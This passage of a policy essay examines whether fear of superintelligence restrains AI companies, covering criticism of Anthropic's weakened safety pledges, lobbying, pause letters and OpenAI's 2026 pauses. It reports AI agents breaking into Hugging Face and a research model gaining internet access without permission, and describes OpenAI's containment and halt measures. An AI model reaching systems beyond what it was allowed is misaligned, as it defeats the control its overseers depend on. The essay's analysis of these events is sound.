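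Newport admits that OpenAI may also have wanted a good score to impress investors before selling shares, but says conversations with people connected to the companies persuaded him that belief in superintelligence was the main cause. Readers can't check those conversations, and a company that wanted only to sell security software might have run the same test just as carelessly. The two explanations suggest different remedies. A government can fine a company for carelessness whatever its motives, but persuading its staff that superintelligence is a fairy tale would help only if Newport is right about why they were careless.

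Both sides often question each other's motives. Yampolskiy compares the AI industry's conflict of interest with that of tobacco companies, which assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe. He thinks people whose careers and shares depend on AI will find it hard to accept that it may be dangerous. O'Sullivan thinks people with the same shares gain by saying AI is dangerous. If people can profit both from denying the danger and from warning of it, the fact that someone profits from a claim is a poor guide to whether it is true.

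### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories wrote that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They accused it of using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public, and concluded that it "is not a safe AI company". Three years earlier, Anthropic's chief executive had signed the same organisation's statement on extinction.

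*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises three charges the Center made against Anthropic in its announcement. The first is that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement but presents it to investors as a central advantage. The second is that in February 2026 it weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when it will slow down or add safeguards, by dropping commitments to pause even if its competitors did not. The third is that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

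More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, and they disagree about the danger. Nate Soares of MIRI expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone, while Steven Pinker thinks most such scenarios are preposterous. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for building AI as fast as possible, also signed. Soares can object that Anthropic might succeed in building a self-improving AI, while someone who doubts it will succeed can still object to the company using the danger to win customers and political influence. The signatures are therefore evidence of widespread distrust of Anthropic, but not of agreement that its technology could end the world.

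The charge about pausing is the most useful for judging whether fear restrains the companies. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that after Jacob Coxon resigned in September, Anthropic defended itself by citing its tests for dangerous abilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy. By then it had already given up its promise to pause even if its rivals did not. In the game above, a company that promises to slow down whatever its rival does gets 0 if the rival races, so sincere and cynical companies alike would be tempted to drop the promise. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, takes the cynical view. She told the press that Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself, and that its policy had always paid too little attention to harm from existing chatbots (quoted in AI Now Institute's *AI company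 Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*).

### The companies' reply

Anthropic says it is trying to start a "race to the top". A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants to show that a developer can be careful and still succeed commercially, so that AI companies will compete on safety. Nathan Calvin, who works for a group that campaigns for AI regulation, asked why anyone should trust Anthropic, and Amodei gave him a similar answer in October (Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026)).

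If the strategy works, we should see other companies copy Anthropic's precautions, and at first they did. Anthropic published its scaling policy in September 2023, and within about eight months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar frameworks. Governments were also asking for such frameworks, so Anthropic wasn't the only influence. Since then the trend has partly reversed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (July 2026) described companies giving up earlier commitments, including broad prohibitions on military work. Companies can also copy a leader that lowers its standards, so Anthropic's decision in February may have made it easier for its rivals to drop their own promises.

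Unlike ordinary advertisements, warnings also invite regulation. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). The company had already faced some backlash in 2025, when David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused it of having an "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations" through Democratic states (404 Media, *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*).

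Sacks and others also accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping the rules to suit itself. According to *Anthropic CEO claps back after Trump officials accuse firm of AI fear-mongering*, they thought the company was spreading fear to get rules that would hurt start-ups, and Amodei denied it. California's SB 53, one of the laws in question, does not fit the accusation well. Anthropic supported the law, which requires AI companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their safety procedures. This exempts small start-ups and puts most of the burden on Anthropic and its largest rivals.

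A federal bill that Anthropic drafted, and that was leaked in October 2026, gives the critics more evidence. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) judged it stronger than a similar existing proposal in some ways and weaker in others. It would have overridden so much state law that he wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing. Anthropic would have had little reason to support SB 53 if it wanted only publicity. Its proposal to override state laws suggests that safety wasn't its only aim either, though a single national rule is easier to follow. Anthropic apparently wants regulation, but only on terms it finds acceptable.

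### Attempts to slow the research

The Future of Life Institute published its pause letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories were reacting to the new model's capabilities and to what they feared would come next, not to an accident. They wanted companies to pause for six months and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. No leading company paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. Musk, who signed the letter, announced a new AI company, xAI, in July, before the six months were over. The letter made it easier to discuss extinction in public, and the Center for AI Safety's statement followed in May, but the research that the letter was meant to stop continued.

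The 1,171 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement of July 2026, worked at frontier AI companies. They included Amodei, several of Anthropic's other founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. They were a small minority of the industry, since Anthropic alone had over 5,000 employees by November. *Pacing the Frontier* said that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that systems might then improve faster than anyone could understand or control.

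They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to slow down deliberately, rather than asking for a pause. Their reasoning matches the game above. The signatories wrote that competitive pressure stops any company or country from slowing down alone, and Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". An agreement could change that if each company could check that the others were complying, for example by monitoring how much computing power they used for automated research. This gives funders a fairly specific research topic, which the 2023 letter did not.

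The statement, a response to a forecast about automated research, committed nobody to anything and did not mention the Hugging Face break-in, which happened the same month. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how the heads of frontier companies went further in September and called for development to slow down. Yet by November, if the Center for AI Safety's charge is accurate, Anthropic was presenting self-improving AI to investors as one of its main strengths, four months after its chief executive had signed a request for ways to slow it. Amodei could reply that he wants everyone to slow down together and has to compete until they do. That is consistent, but it means his fear has no visible effect on the company's pace until somebody else acts.

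OpenAI stopped some of its work in 2026, but only for short periods. On 18 August, about a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, 2026). The timing suggests that the break-in was at least part of the reason. OpenAI next stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, because a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

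This pause changed how the company works. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it now trains its frontier models with no live internet connection and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must also review a model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before its release. Engineers can build all of these measures and inspectors could check them, and OpenAI could introduce them without waiting for its rivals.

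The pause also shows how a precaution can hold up useful work, as the Stanford panel had warned. OpenAI stopped both training and evaluating its best models, and evaluation is how researchers find out what a model might do. Better containment justifies a delay of less than two weeks, but a long ban on risky tests would be harder to justify.

Fear, as well as the incident, prompted OpenAI to act. Many software companies would treat a program that reached the internet without permission as a routine fault and fix it without stopping anything else. OpenAI probably stopped because people there could imagine what a more capable model might do with the same access. OpenAI learned from the incident which fault to repair, which the signatories of the 2023 letter could not have told anyone.

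Politicians have proposed going much further. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that this ban would cover systems already in use. If so, the bill could block much ordinary research, including work on making those systems safer, and would be the first real example of ITIF's old complaint.

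The bill has not become law, so it has not stopped any research. It appeared the same month Coxon resigned and about two months after the break-in. Both events probably helped its supporters, but a ban on machines nobody has built is mainly a response to fear of what they would do. In November, Casar called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement and said it should be a priority for the next Congress. More than 100 protesters, including Coxon, demanded the same ban outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Legislators would have to decide what counts as self-improvement, because AI already writes much of the code at the leading companies, and a ban that covered all of it would stop far more than the protesters want.
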